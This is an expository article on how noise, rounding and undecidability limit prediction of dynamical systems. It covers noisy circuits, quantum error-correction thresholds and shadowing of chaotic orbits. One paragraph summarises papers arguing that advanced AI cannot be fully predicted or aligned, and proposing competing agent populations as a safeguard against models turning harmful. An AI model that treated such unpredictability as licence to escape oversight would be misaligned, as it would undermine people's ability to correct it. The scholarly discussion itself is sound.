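# Noise, finite precision and undecidability in dynamical systems

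## What undecidability, irreducibility and noise mean

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule that gives the next state from the present one. Examples include planets moving under gravity, the weather, a computer running a program, and a grid of cells that change colour according to the colours of their neighbours. Applying the rule once is usually easy, but questions about the long run are hard, such as whether a planet will ever leave its orbit, what climate a model of the atmosphere settles into, or whether a program will stop. Some dynamical systems can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can answer every question about the long-run behaviour of these systems.

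Real systems are also noisy, in that small errors enter at every step. Noise makes prediction worse over the next few steps, but it can make long-run prediction better. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2018), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, proved for a broad class of systems that a small random disturbance at each step makes the long-run statistics computable, even where they were not computable without it. They compare this to weather forecasting, where forecasters may be unable to tell whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for the first of September next year.

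However, an ordinary computer computes reliably despite physical noise, although Braverman and his co-authors point out that it would need unlimited storage to run every program. The effect of noise therefore depends largely on the exact question asked about long-run behavior and on the kind of noise.

### What no algorithm can decide

The standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a control unit with finitely many internal states and an unbounded tape of cells, each holding one symbol. At every step the control unit reads the symbol under its head, writes a symbol in its place, moves the head one cell left or right, and enters its next state or halts. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape.

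The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. No algorithm decides this correctly in every case. If one did, a programmer could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own text, then loops forever if the answer is "halts" and halts if the answer is "loops". The algorithm would be wrong about that program whichever answer it gave.

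Whether a program halts is an undecidable question because no single method can answer it for every program. The term "undecidable" applies to an infinite family of cases, never to a single one. Any particular program either halts or does not, and software tools regularly prove that particular programs, such as routines in device drivers, always finish.

If a program halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but a program that is still running after a year might halt later or run forever. Questions whose yes-answers can be confirmed in this way are called semi-decidable.

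Logicians also rank questions that are harder than halting. The class Δ2 contains the questions an algorithm could settle if it could look up answers to the halting problem. The class Π2 contains the questions of the form "for every n there is an m such that some checkable condition holds", such as whether a program halts on every input.

Decidable questions differ in how much time and memory they take to answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The definition sets no limit on time, and researchers believe the hardest problems in the class need exponential time, although nobody has proved it.

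### Reaching a region and visiting it often

A machine halts if it ever enters one of its halted states. Similarly, for any dynamical system, one can ask whether a trajectory, meaning the sequence of states from a given start, ever reaches a certain region. This is different from asking how often the trajectory visits the region, because a single visit in a billion years counts as reaching it but adds almost nothing to the share of time spent there.

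A probability distribution can describe the share of time a system spends in each state. Suppose that a system has two states, A and B. At each step it moves from A to B with probability 0.1 and from B to A with probability 0.2, and otherwise it stays where it is. If the probability of being in A is p now, it will be 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) after one step. Setting the two equal gives p = 2/3. The distribution with 2/3 on A and 1/3 on B therefore does not change from step to step, and mathematicians call such a distribution an invariant measure. This chain has only one invariant measure and approaches it from any starting distribution. A chain that begins in A is there with probability 0.9 after one step, 0.83 after two and about 0.676 after ten.

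This example is a small version of the opening puzzle. Without the randomness, the system stays forever wherever it starts. Its next step is perfectly predictable, but every split between A and B is invariant, so the long-run shares depend entirely on the start. With the randomness, the next state is uncertain, but a line of algebra gives the long-run shares.

Deterministic systems often have many invariant measures, most of them of little practical interest. For example, the rule that squares a number between 0 and 1 leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, so a distribution with all its weight on either point is invariant. Only the starting point 1 produces the distribution at 1, because every other starting point converges to 0. An invariant measure is physical if it gives the long-run frequencies for a set of starting points of positive volume. The squaring rule's physical measure is therefore the one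 with all its weight on 0.

A measure is computable if an algorithm can approximate its probabilities to any requested accuracy. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (Braverman, Schneider and Rojas, 2019) defines this for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Given two rational endpoints and a tolerance δ, the algorithm must return a rational number within δ of the probability that the state lies between the endpoints. The definition does not limit running time, so a computable measure may still take too long to compute in practice. A computable rule also does not guarantee a computable invariant measure.

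### Three models of noise, and rounding

Researchers use several models of noise, and results that hold for one can fail for another. In each model, the noise level ε is the size or frequency of the errors.

In the worst-case model, the state may land anywhere within a distance ε of where the rule would put it. The model assigns no probabilities to these errors. The question is whether some sequence of permitted errors could carry the system into a given region.

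Both papers just described model noise as a single random displacement of the whole state. The system moves from its state x to f(x), the state the rule prescribes, and then to a random point around f(x). The displacement may be uniform over a ball of radius ε, or Gaussian with a width controlled by ε.

Independent faults are a kind of noise in systems with many components, such as the gates of a circuit or the cells of a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule). At every step, each component malfunctions with probability ε, independently of the others.

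The squaring rule shows how the choice of noise model can change an answer. If the state starts at 0.5, does it ever rise above 0.9? With worst-case errors of at most 0.01, it cannot, because it is at most 0.26 after one step and below 0.08 after two, and errors this small cannot bring it back up. Gaussian displacements with a typical size of 0.01 have no upper limit. If a state that would overshoot an end of the interval stops there, then given unlimited time a rare run of errors will carry it above 0.9. The answer is then yes, although the share of time spent above 0.9 is negligible. This is one reason why research on random noise is mostly about frequencies. Braverman, Schneider and Rojas explicitly replace the question of whether a system will ever fall into a region with the question of how likely it is to be there as time goes to infinity.

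Random displacement and independent faults also leave a system with different amounts of memory. Displacements of size 0.001 on the interval from 0 to 1 leave only about a thousand distinguishable positions, or roughly ten bits. If each of a million cells fails with probability 0.001 at each step, about a thousand go wrong per step, and a suitable rule can use the large majority of correct cells to repair the faulty ones.

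Noise is *information-erasing* if only a bounded amount of information about earlier states can be recovered afterwards, whatever the encoding or repair method. It is *correctable* if it is weak and local enough for redundancy and repair to preserve stored information for as long as needed. Independent faults are not automatically correctable, because the system still has to repair them.

Finite precision differs from random noise because rounding is deterministic. A computer that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits rounds each result the same way every time, so the same starting value always gives the same sequence. For example, repeatedly squaring 0.5 and rounding to three decimals gives 0.25, 0.063, 0.004, 0. The rounded sequence reaches 0 at the fourth step, but the exact one never does. Rounding errors have a maximum size, so a theorem about worst-case errors of that size covers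 them, while a theorem that assumes random errors does not.

### Why finite machines are decidable, and why that helps so little

Rounding leaves a system with finitely many states, which makes the long-run behaviour of a deterministic system decidable. A machine with S bits of memory, counting everything that affects its next move, has at most 2^S configurations. If it has not halted after 2^S steps, it must have repeated a configuration, and because its rule is deterministic and it receives no outside input, it will repeat the same loop forever. Whether such a machine halts is therefore decidable. The problem is also in PSPACE, because the test needs little more than S bits beyond the machine's own memory to count the steps.

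The argument still holds when a machine makes random errors. As Braverman and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, a randomised machine with S bits is a chain like the one on A and B above, but with 2^S states, and a computer can find its long-run distributions using memory polynomial in S.

Whether a real computer with fixed memory and no outside input will halt is always decidable in the strict sense. But running it until it halts or repeats a configuration can take too long to be practical. With 100 bits of memory, enough for about a dozen characters of text, this could take up to 2^100 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is some 40 trillion years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. For a memory of a million bits, the number of configurations has about 300,000 digits.

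A large bound does not prove that prediction is hard, because it only limits how long one crude method could take. A binary counter with a hundred digits passes through all 2^100 of its states, but its state at any moment is easy to work out. Complexity theory gives better evidence of difficulty. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) considered patterns in a cellular automaton with a finite number of cells. Running the automaton for long enough always determines a pattern's fate. But if the automaton is a universal computer, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is then as hard as any problem in PSPACE and presumably takes more than polynomial time, although this depends on the unproven belief about PSPACE mentioned earlier.

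### Computational irreducibility

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of the software company Wolfram Research, built a much broader claim on this foundation, which he calls computational irreducibility. His 1985 paper starts from the idea that physical processes are computations. Predicting a system without tracing each step requires a computation more sophisticated than the system's own. If the system can act as a universal computer, no such computation is available, because the predicting device is also a computer, and no computer can perform more sophisticated computations than a universal one. In such cases, Wolfram wrote, "the behavior of the system can be found only by direct simulation or observation".

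His example is the value of one cell after t steps of a cellular automaton. Apart from the rule and the starting pattern, the length of the question is the number of digits in t. For a simple repetitive rule, finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question. For a universal automaton, it takes on the order of t steps, which is exponentially longer. If t is 1,000,000, the question has seven digits but the answer takes about a million updates. Undecidability arises when t has no limit, as when one asks whether a pattern will grow forever or die out.

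Wolfram knew that the known ways of building universal computers out of physical systems were arcane, but he proposed, without proof, that irreducibility is common in physics. He restated the claim in his 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, and distinguished irreducibility from chaos. Chaos limits prediction because nobody knows the starting state exactly. Irreducibility would limit prediction even for someone who knew the rules and the starting state perfectly, because predicting the outcome would still take almost as many computational steps as the system itself takes.

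The book's Principle of Computational Equivalence also gives a reason to expect this nearly everywhere. According to Wolfram, almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations of equivalent sophistication, so no predictor has an advantage over it. It is still an open question how general this is. Wolfram describes one class of systems that look complex but are reducible, and "strongly" suspects that such systems are very rare.

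The book's argument from universality to unpredictability seems weaker than its tone suggests. If a system can run any program, then for some starting states there is no useful shortcut for predicting its later behavior. But there may still be shortcuts for typical starting states, or for coarse features such as long-run averages.

Irreducibility also has no settled formal definition. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) offers one based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Under this definition, a process is irreducible if the complexity of its output, given the input, approaches the resources needed to run the process. This fails as stated because the process is itself a program that turns the input into the output, so the complexity never exceeds a fixed length, however long the process runs. The paper's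 second definition is closer to Wolfram's meaning. Under it, a process is irreducible if, for almost all starting states, the efficiency of prediction with a fixed amount of computation falls to zero as the time horizon grows.

Wolfram and others have since extended the argument to populations of AI systems. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, imagines a "civilization of AIs" that people could predict about as well as they predict the weather, even if they had chosen its rules. He allows that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, or predictable features, and that people would observe only aggregates, which may follow large-scale laws. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, argue from universality and Gödel's incompleteness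 theorems that nobody can fully predict or align an advanced AI. They propose a diverse population of competing agents as a safeguard, because the probability that all of them turn harmful at once would fall exponentially with their number. This exponential fall requires the agents to fail more or less independently, but when language models debated ethical questions in their own experiments, agreements clearly outnumbered disagreements. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes more narrowly from the same theory that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, but that developers could still build particular systems with guarantees from the start.

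## From 1952: reliable computation from unreliable gates

A system that can compute in principle is unpredictable in practice only if its computations stay correct despite its faults. The mathematician John von Neumann addressed this problem in lectures at the California Institute of Technology in 1952, published in 1956. He modelled a computer as a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take a few bits (zeros or ones) and output one. Each gate fails independently with probability ε. A circuit of ten thousand gates with ε = 0.001 has about ten faults per run, and a single fault can spoil the answer.

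Brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts. This led von Neumann to guess that a suitable design could make noisy circuits reliable too, as *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) recounts.

### Voting with gates that also fail

Von Neumann's construction, which he called multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of many wires. It replaces each gate with a row of copies, each taking one wire from every input bundle. Some output wires will be wrong, either because a copy failed or because it received a wrong input. Without correction, these errors would build up from stage to stage.

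Each computing stage therefore feeds into a restoring stage, which splits every wire three ways, shuffles the wires in a random order fixed in advance, and passes them in threes to majority gates. A majority gate outputs the value that at least two of its inputs share, and it fails with probability ε like any other gate. Later designs replaced the random shuffle with explicit wiring, although *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) points out that they were still not local, meaning they needed connections between distant parts of the circuit.

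Suppose that each input to a majority gate is wrong with probability p, independently of the other two. Exactly two inputs are wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three are wrong with probability p³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability m = 3p² − 2p³. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The probability of this is m(1 − ε) + (1 − m)ε, which equals

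ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

Applying the formula repeatedly gives the error after several rounds of voting. Here both bundles start with 30% of their wires wrong:

| Rounds of voting | Error when ε = 0.05 | Error when ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.330 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.353 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.371 |
| 5 | 0.072 | 0.400 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.443 |
| 20 | 0.059 | 0.481 |

With the better gates, voting reduces the error to 5.9% and keeps it there, but with the worse gates, each round adds more errors than it removes, and the error rate on the wires drifts towards 50%.

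The critical value of ε is 1/6. The quantity x = 1/2 − p measures how far the wires are from coin tosses. When x is small, a perfect three-way vote multiplies it by 3/2. A gate that fails with probability ε then multiplies the result by 1 − 2ε. The product, (3/2)(1 − 2ε), is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/6. If ε is above 1/6, x shrinks at every round, even if every wire starts out correct, because votes amplify a large x by less than 3/2. Majority gates with five inputs amplify a small x by 15/8, which raises the critical value to 7/30, or about 0.23.

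Holding a value is easier than computing with it, so *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) distinguishes a denoising threshold from a computation threshold. Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller proved in 1991 that the limit for computation with three-input gates is also 1/6, at least for formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output goes to only one other gate. In their scheme, as *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017) describes it, the gates that do the computing can have any error rate below 1/2. Their output only has to be right slightly more than half the time because majority gates then amplify that advantage, so the 1/6 limit comes from the majority gates.

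### What reliability costs

If ε = 0.01, a bundle settles with about 1.03% of its wires wrong. A row of two-input gates acting on two such bundles raises this to at most about 3%, and one round of votes lowers it to 1.3%. If errors on different wires were independent, the chance that at least a tenth of the wires are wrong at the settled level would be less than one in a million for a bundle of 100 wires and below 10⁻⁶⁰ for 1,000 wires.

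This chance falls exponentially with the width of the bundle, so the width only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of gates. Going from a thousand gates to a million roughly doubles the width. Roland Dobrushin and S. I. Ortyukov proved in 1977 that a circuit of N gates has a reliable version with on the order of N log N gates.

They also argued that some functions, such as parity, need the logarithmic factor. Parity is whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd. Changing any input changes the answer, so the circuit must read every input correctly. If only c gates read a certain input, all of them fail together with probability ε^c, and the circuit then behaves as if that input had the opposite value. To make this unlikely for all n inputs, c must grow with log n, so the circuit needs on the order of n log n gates. Other researchers found errors in the original proof, and Peter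 Gács and Anna Gál published a corrected one in 1994. Nicholas Pippenger had shown in 1985 that most functions need only a constant factor of extra gates, because they already require very large circuits without noise.

In communication, by contrast, a suitable code can protect a long message with a fixed amount of redundancy per bit. In *On the Capacity of Noisy Computations*, Simon (2016) reviews attempts to find an equivalent for computation. For some operations, including a bit-by-bit AND of two messages, no fixed amount of redundancy per bit is enough if the messages are encoded separately and decoding is one-to-one. Encoding the messages together can avoid this limit, but a reliable encoder that sees both could compute the answer itself.

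### How information decays along noisy paths

The calculation for 1/6 leaves open whether a better-designed circuit could tolerate more noise. In *Signal Propagation and Noisy Circuits* (1999), William Evans and Leonard Schulman tracked information from the inputs to the output to bound what any circuit can do. A gate that flips its output with probability ε passes on at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)² of the information that reaches it about an input. After L gates in a row, at most a fraction (1 − 2ε)^(2L) of it remains.

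Redundancy helps because information can travel along many paths. But if each gate has k inputs, at most k^L paths of length L lead to the output, and together they carry at most (k(1 − 2ε)²)^L. If k(1 − 2ε)² is less than 1, noise removes information faster than the extra paths can replace it. For three-input gates, this happens when ε exceeds about 0.211. Above that level, a circuit that must be right nine times in ten can only compute functions of a single input, however many gates it has. The bound does not show what general circuits can do when ε is between 1/6 and 0.211.

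Noise below the limit still slows computation. For three-input gates with ε = 0.1, the bound implies that a function of many inputs needs a circuit about 1.7 times as deep as it would without noise. A deeper circuit takes longer to compute because depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

### Why repair needs fresh bits

A majority vote takes in three bits and puts out one, so it discards the record of which input was wrong. In *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues (1996) studied circuits that cannot discard information. Every gate in a reversible circuit has as many outputs as inputs, and its outputs determine its inputs. Reversible circuits without noise can compute anything that ordinary circuits can, and so can ordinary circuits with sufficiently weak noise, but reversible circuits with noise are far more limited.

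In their model, all the bits enter at the start, and the bit on each wire then flips with probability p at every time step. They measured the information in n bits as n minus the entropy. This is n when the state is fully known and zero when every pattern is equally likely. Reversible gates leave it unchanged, because they only rearrange the possible patterns. The noise multiplies it by at most (1 − 2p)² per step, so at most n(1 − 2p)^(2t) is left after t steps.

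For a million bits and p = 0.01, every output bit is within one percentage point of a coin toss after about 550 steps. Doubling the memory extends the computation by only 17 steps. A reversible circuit under this noise must therefore have a size that grows exponentially with its running time. Aharonov and colleagues also gave a construction of exponential size. For a computation of d steps, it starts with 3^d copies of each bit, takes a majority vote at each step and continues with a third of the copies.

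Spare bits supplied at the start do not help for long because they decay while they wait. The limit disappears if the circuit can bring in new bits with known values at any time. It also disappears if only gates fail, because spare bits on idle wires then keep their values until the circuit uses them. In an ordinary computer, irreversible gates provide these new bits by erasing old values. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this erasure must release heat, so a computer that keeps correcting its errors needs a source of energy and a way to remove heat.

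### The quantum threshold theorem

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1. Qubits are far more fragile than ordinary bits, and they can't be protected by three-way votes on copies, because quantum mechanics makes it impossible to copy an unknown quantum state. Quantum error correction instead spreads one logical qubit over many physical qubits. Extra qubits are used to check repeatedly whether groups of neighbours are consistent, without revealing the stored value, and a conventional computer called a decoder works out which errors probably occurred.

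Several groups proved the quantum threshold theorem in the late 1990s. If every component fails with a probability below a fixed threshold, added redundancy can make an arbitrarily long quantum computation as reliable as desired. Aharonov and colleagues proved that a noisy quantum circuit whose qubits all enter at the start must grow exponentially with its running time, so error correction needs fresh qubits during the computation.

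For common codes, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where p is the physical error rate and p_th is the threshold. The code distance d is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored value without detection. When p is below the threshold, raising d by 2 divides the logical error rate by a factor Λ of about p_th/p. When p is above the threshold, raising d increases the logical error rate.

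*Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) derives a threshold for the surface code, which arranges qubits on a square grid, by counting paths. A logical error requires a chain of errors and mistaken corrections that crosses the grid. At least half of the qubits in the chain must have errors, since otherwise the decoder would have found the right correction. If each qubit has an error with probability p, the probability of this for a given chain of length ℓ is at most 2^ℓ p^(ℓ/2). A chain has at most three ways to continue at each step, so a grid d qubits wide has at most d·3^ℓ chains of that length. The probability that any of them causes a logical error is therefore at most d(36p)^(ℓ/2), which shrinks as ℓ grows if p is below 1/36. The calculation is crude and assumes perfect measurements. With realistic hardware faults, *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction* (2025)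 puts the threshold between about 0.1% and 1% per gate.

### Experiments below the threshold

Google's quantum computing group showed this suppression in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (*Nature*, online December 2024). Surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 gave Λ = 2.14. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had a logical error rate of 0.143% per cycle of checks. It stored a state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit. When the researchers added enough errors, the ranking of the three codes reversed, as the theorem predicts. By November 2025 Google had reduced the distance-7 error rate to 0.0772%, according to *Reinforcement learning control of quantum error correction*.

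Other groups have since reported similar results with different hardware. In December 2025, a Chinese team announced a distance-7 surface code on its Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor, with errors that also fell as distance increased, according to Geo.tv's *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025). Quantinuum, which builds trapped-ion computers, reported in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (2026) an error rate of 0.021% per logical qubit per round for a distance-3 code, which a distance-6 version reduced by a factor of 4.52.

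The lowest rates come from a later Quantinuum experiment. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested colour codes, which arrange qubits in a honeycomb pattern. They measured rates of 0.055% per cycle at distance 3, 0.0038% at distance 5 and 0.0005% at distance 7, with Λ = 12. The distance-7 figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so its uncertainty is large. Trapped-ion cycles are also much slower than Google's, which last 1.1 microseconds.

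Many applications need logical error rates below 10⁻¹⁰. If Λ stayed constant, Google's 2024 device would reach that rate at distance 51, with about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit. Quantinuum's would reach it at distance 17, with 433. Both estimates depend on errors continuing to behave as they do in small codes.

### Assumptions behind the theorems

The threshold results above assume that faults are independent, that their rate stays constant, that fresh bits are always available, and that repairs happen everywhere at once.

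Google's experiments show that error correction works less well when faults are not independent. One experiment used a simpler code, which protects against only one kind of error, at distances up to 29. Adding qubits stopped helping at an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁰, because roughly once an hour, or every three billion cycles, a burst of errors struck about 30 neighbouring qubits at once. Errors can also be linked in time. Google's *Resolving and Suppressing Temporally Correlated Noise in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a test in which repeating the checks should make the answer more reliable. On the largest grid, each extra cycle halved the error at first, but after about ten cycles the reduction dropped to 9% per cycle. Some qubits were heating into a higher energy state and staying there, which disrupted the checks around them for many cycles. A redesigned circuit reduced the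 error at 60 cycles about a hundredfold.

Lavasani and colleagues found no significant correlations beyond adjacent cycles, but their distance-7 runs covered only 580,000 cycles, too few to detect events as rare as Google's bursts. Majority voting among language models' outputs is also much less useful if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

Fault rates also vary between components and over time. On an IBM processor whose average component was below the threshold, a few poor qubits largely cancelled the benefit of a larger code, according to *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026). Even after the researchers worked around the defects, the distance-5 code performed only about as well as the best distance-3 codes. Control settings also drift, and operators have usually had to stop the machine to recalibrate it. In the experiment that gave the 0.0772%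 figure, Google trained a learning algorithm to adjust the settings continuously, using the error checks as its signal. When the researchers added artificial drift, the algorithm made the logical error rate 2.4 times as stable, or 3.5 times when it also adjusted the decoder.

Measuring and resetting used qubits makes them fresh again and removes the entropy that errors add. A reset that misses some qubits leads to more logical errors. In Quantinuum's machine, qubits can leak into energy levels outside the two that represent 0 and 1. The machine already swapped its data qubits regularly with newly reset ones. Adding laser pulses that returned leaked qubits to use reduced logical errors a further fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

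Repairs also have to keep pace with faults as the memory grows. If a single device repaired a million bits one per step, each bit would go a million steps between repairs. With a fault probability of 0.001 per step, it would flip about a thousand times in that interval, so its original value would be lost. Von Neumann's restoring stage avoids this by acting on all wires at once. In some noisy cellular automata, all cells likewise make repairs simultaneously, each using only its neighbours' states. A standard Turing machine changes only one cell per step, so it cannot repair a long tape this way.

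## From 1967: whether rounded simulations of chaos can be trusted

Error correction works for bits because each bit has only two valid values, so a circuit can push a disturbed signal back to the nearer one. The numbers in a weather simulation aren't restricted in this way, so when a computer rounds off the sixteenth digit of a temperature, the error can't be detected from the result. In a chaotic system, the error then grows exponentially.

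*Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi, 1987) illustrates how quickly rounding errors can spoil a computed orbit. If errors double at each step and the computer keeps 50 bits, or about 15 digits, the computed orbit after 50 steps is unrelated to the exact orbit from the same starting point. Yet numerical studies often run for hundreds of thousands of steps.

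The order of two multiplications can change the result of a chaotic simulation. The logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), is a standard example of chaos. In *Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)*, Silva, Milani and colleagues (2016) ran it twice with r = 3.8 and a starting value of 0.4, computing each step as (rx)(1 − x) in one run and as r(x(1 − x)) in the other. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic, but after 51 steps the results differed by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, hundreds of millions of times the rounding error of a single step.

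### The shadowing lemma

A computed orbit that diverges from the exact orbit with the same starting point may still stay close to an exact orbit with a slightly different starting point. If so, the simulation shows something the system can really do.

Let f be the rule of the system. A sequence of states x₀, x₁, x₂, … is an ε-pseudo-orbit if the distance from f(xₖ) to xₖ₊₁ is at most ε for every k. This is the worst-case model of noise, which covers rounding errors of at most ε. An exact orbit y₀, y₁, y₂, … shadows the pseudo-orbit within δ if xₖ and yₖ are at most δ apart for every k.

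A system has the shadowing property if for every δ > 0 there is an ε > 0 such that every ε-pseudo-orbit has an exact orbit that stays within δ of it. The same ε must work for every pseudo-orbit, however long.

Dmitri Anosov published the basic result for uniformly hyperbolic systems in 1967. Rufus Bowen extended it in 1975 to Axiom A systems, a wider class that researchers have since also studied as possible computers. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, the directions at every point split into expanding ones and contracting ones, which the rule stretches or shrinks, respectively, by at least a fixed factor. For example, at every point, the rule (x, y) → (2x + y, x + y) mod 1 stretches distances by a factor of about 2.62 in one direction and shrinks them by the same factor in another.

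The proof is easiest to see for the doubling map, x → 2x mod 1, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the part after the point. The endpoints 0 and 1 count as the same point, and every direction is expanding. Suppose that a computer has produced x₀, …, x_N with errors of at most ε. The trick is to build the exact orbit backwards from the last point, y_N = x_N:

- Two points double to y_N, and one of them is near x_{N−1}. Because doubling x_{N−1} gives a result within ε of x_N, this point is within ε/2 of x_{N−1}. It becomes y_{N−1}.
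- One step further back, the distance is at most half of ε + ε/2, or 3ε/4.
- The next bounds are 7ε/8 and 15ε/16, and they never reach ε.

The exact orbit from y₀ therefore stays within ε of the computed one at every step. Stretching, which makes errors grow forwards in time, makes them shrink when the orbit is traced backwards. *Pseudo-orbit shadowing in the family of tent maps* (Coven, Kan and Yorke, 1988) gives a general version of this argument that also covers infinite orbits. In contracting directions, errors shrink forwards in time, so the full proof fixes the shadowing orbit's contracting coordinates from the past and its expanding coordinates from the future.

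### Ten million steps of the logistic map

Most systems that people simulate are not uniformly hyperbolic. The logistic map with r = 3.8 is flat at its peak, where x = 1/2 and the next value is 0.95. Moving x a distance u from 1/2 lowers the next value by only 3.8u², so to offset an error of 10⁻¹⁴ near the peak, the previous point has to move by about 5 × 10⁻⁸, several million times the error. If rounding pushes a value above 0.95, no previous point leads to it.

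Hammel and colleagues nevertheless proved that an exact orbit of this map stays within 10⁻⁸ of a computed one for ten million steps. They computed the orbit on a Cray X-MP supercomputer, starting at 0.4. They also conjectured that, in general, with errors of size ε, one can expect shadowing within √ε for about 1/√ε steps, which is ten million steps for ε = 10⁻¹⁴.

The experiment by Silva and colleagues confirms that errors grow quickly, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. They concluded that the theorem fails on modern computers because their errors exceeded 10⁻⁸ within a hundred steps. However, they compared orbits from the same starting point, and a shadowing orbit can start somewhere else.

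When shadowing fails in one dimension, it often fails mildly. A tent map rises in a straight line with slope s and then falls with slope −s. Coven and his co-authors proved that tent maps have the shadowing property for almost every s between 1 and 2, but that there are uncountably many exceptions, some arbitrarily close to every slope in that range. For an exceptional slope, with probability one, a randomly chosen pseudo-orbit has no shadow. But an exact orbit of a slightly steeper tent map always shadows it, because the steeper map has a higher peak and can reach the values that errors pushed above the original map's peak.

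Nusse and Yorke (1988), in *Is Every Approximate Trajectory of Some Process Near an Exact Trajectory*, extended this to the logistic map for all but countably many values of r. In these cases the computer follows an exact orbit of a slightly different system. The difference matters little for a physical model whose parameters are measured to only a few digits.

### When no exact orbit stays close

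Shadowing can fail much more severely in systems with several variables. In some of them, the number of expanding directions changes along the orbit. The failure occurs when a direction contracts for a while and then expands.

Suppose that distances in one direction halve at each of 40 steps and then begin to double. A rounding error of 10⁻¹⁵ made at the turning point will then grow. An exact orbit could stay close to the computed one only if it reached the turning point already displaced by the same amount. Because the first 40 steps shrink displacements by a factor of 2⁴⁰, the exact orbit would have to start about 0.001 away from the computed one. With 50 contracting steps, it would have to start about 1 away, which may be as large as the whole system.

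In 1994 physicists traced failures of shadowing in a simulated physical system to growth exponents that fluctuate around zero, and they expected the problem to be common in systems with many variables. According to *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability*, such a system may have no exact orbit of reasonable length near any computed one. How long a simulation stays valid depends sensitively on its starting point. Short shadowing times follow a power law, but the probability of long ones falls exponentially with their length, so a long valid run is very unlikely.

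Researchers usually accept that individual computed orbits are wrong and rely on statistics instead. *Clean Numerical Simulation* (2016) disputes this for statistics that change over time, arguing that ordinary double-precision arithmetic gets them wrong even in simple chaotic systems such as the Lorenz equations and the three-body problem. It proposes reducing numerical errors to a negligible size over a limited interval. Long-run averages need a separate justification, which shadowing alone does not provide.

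### An exact orbit with the wrong statistics

Lanford (1998), in *Informal Remarks on the Orbit Structure of Discrete Approximations to Chaotic Maps*, pointed out that the shadowing orbit may not be typical. The doubling map is an extreme example.

If x is stored as a binary fraction with 53 digits after the point, doubling it moves every digit one place to the left, and a zero fills the last place. Keeping only the fractional part drops the digit that crossed the point. For example, 0.6875 is 0.1011 in binary, and its orbit is 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0. Any 53-digit number reaches 0 within 53 steps and stays there.

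Almost every exact starting point has an endless binary expansion in which all blocks of digits of the same length are equally frequent. Its orbit spreads evenly over the interval and averages 1/2, whereas the computed average tends to 0. The calculation involves no rounding, so the computed orbit is an exact orbit and the shadowing distance is zero. But it is one of the tiny minority of orbits that end at 0.

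### How soon a rounded orbit repeats

Most maps do not discard all of a number's digits in this way, but a deterministic orbit on finitely many values must still end in a cycle. Lanford describes a method, which he first heard from the physicist David Ruelle, for estimating the cycle's length. Suppose each of N representable values has a fixed successor chosen at random. An orbit then picks new values at random until it hits one it has visited before.

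The probability that the first n values are all different is about e^(−n²/2N). Summing this over n gives an average of √(πN/2) steps before the first repeat. The repeated value is equally likely to be any of the earlier ones, so on average half of the steps belong to the cycle and the other half lead up to it. The average cycle length is therefore about √(πN/8).

Lanford tested the map x → 2x + 0.5x(1 − x) mod 1, which stretches small distances by a factor of at least 1.5. He shifted it to the interval from 1 to 2, where double precision has 2⁵² evenly spaced values, so the formula gives a cycle length of 42 million steps. About half of his 1,000 random starts ended in a cycle of 27.6 million steps and about a third in one of 88.2 million. The average cycle length over all the starts was about 43 million steps. The agreement is partly luck, because cycle structures change erratically with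 details such as the number of grid points. On a grid of 2²⁴ points, one cycle of 5,300 steps attracted all but two starting values, but with one point fewer there were ten cycles.

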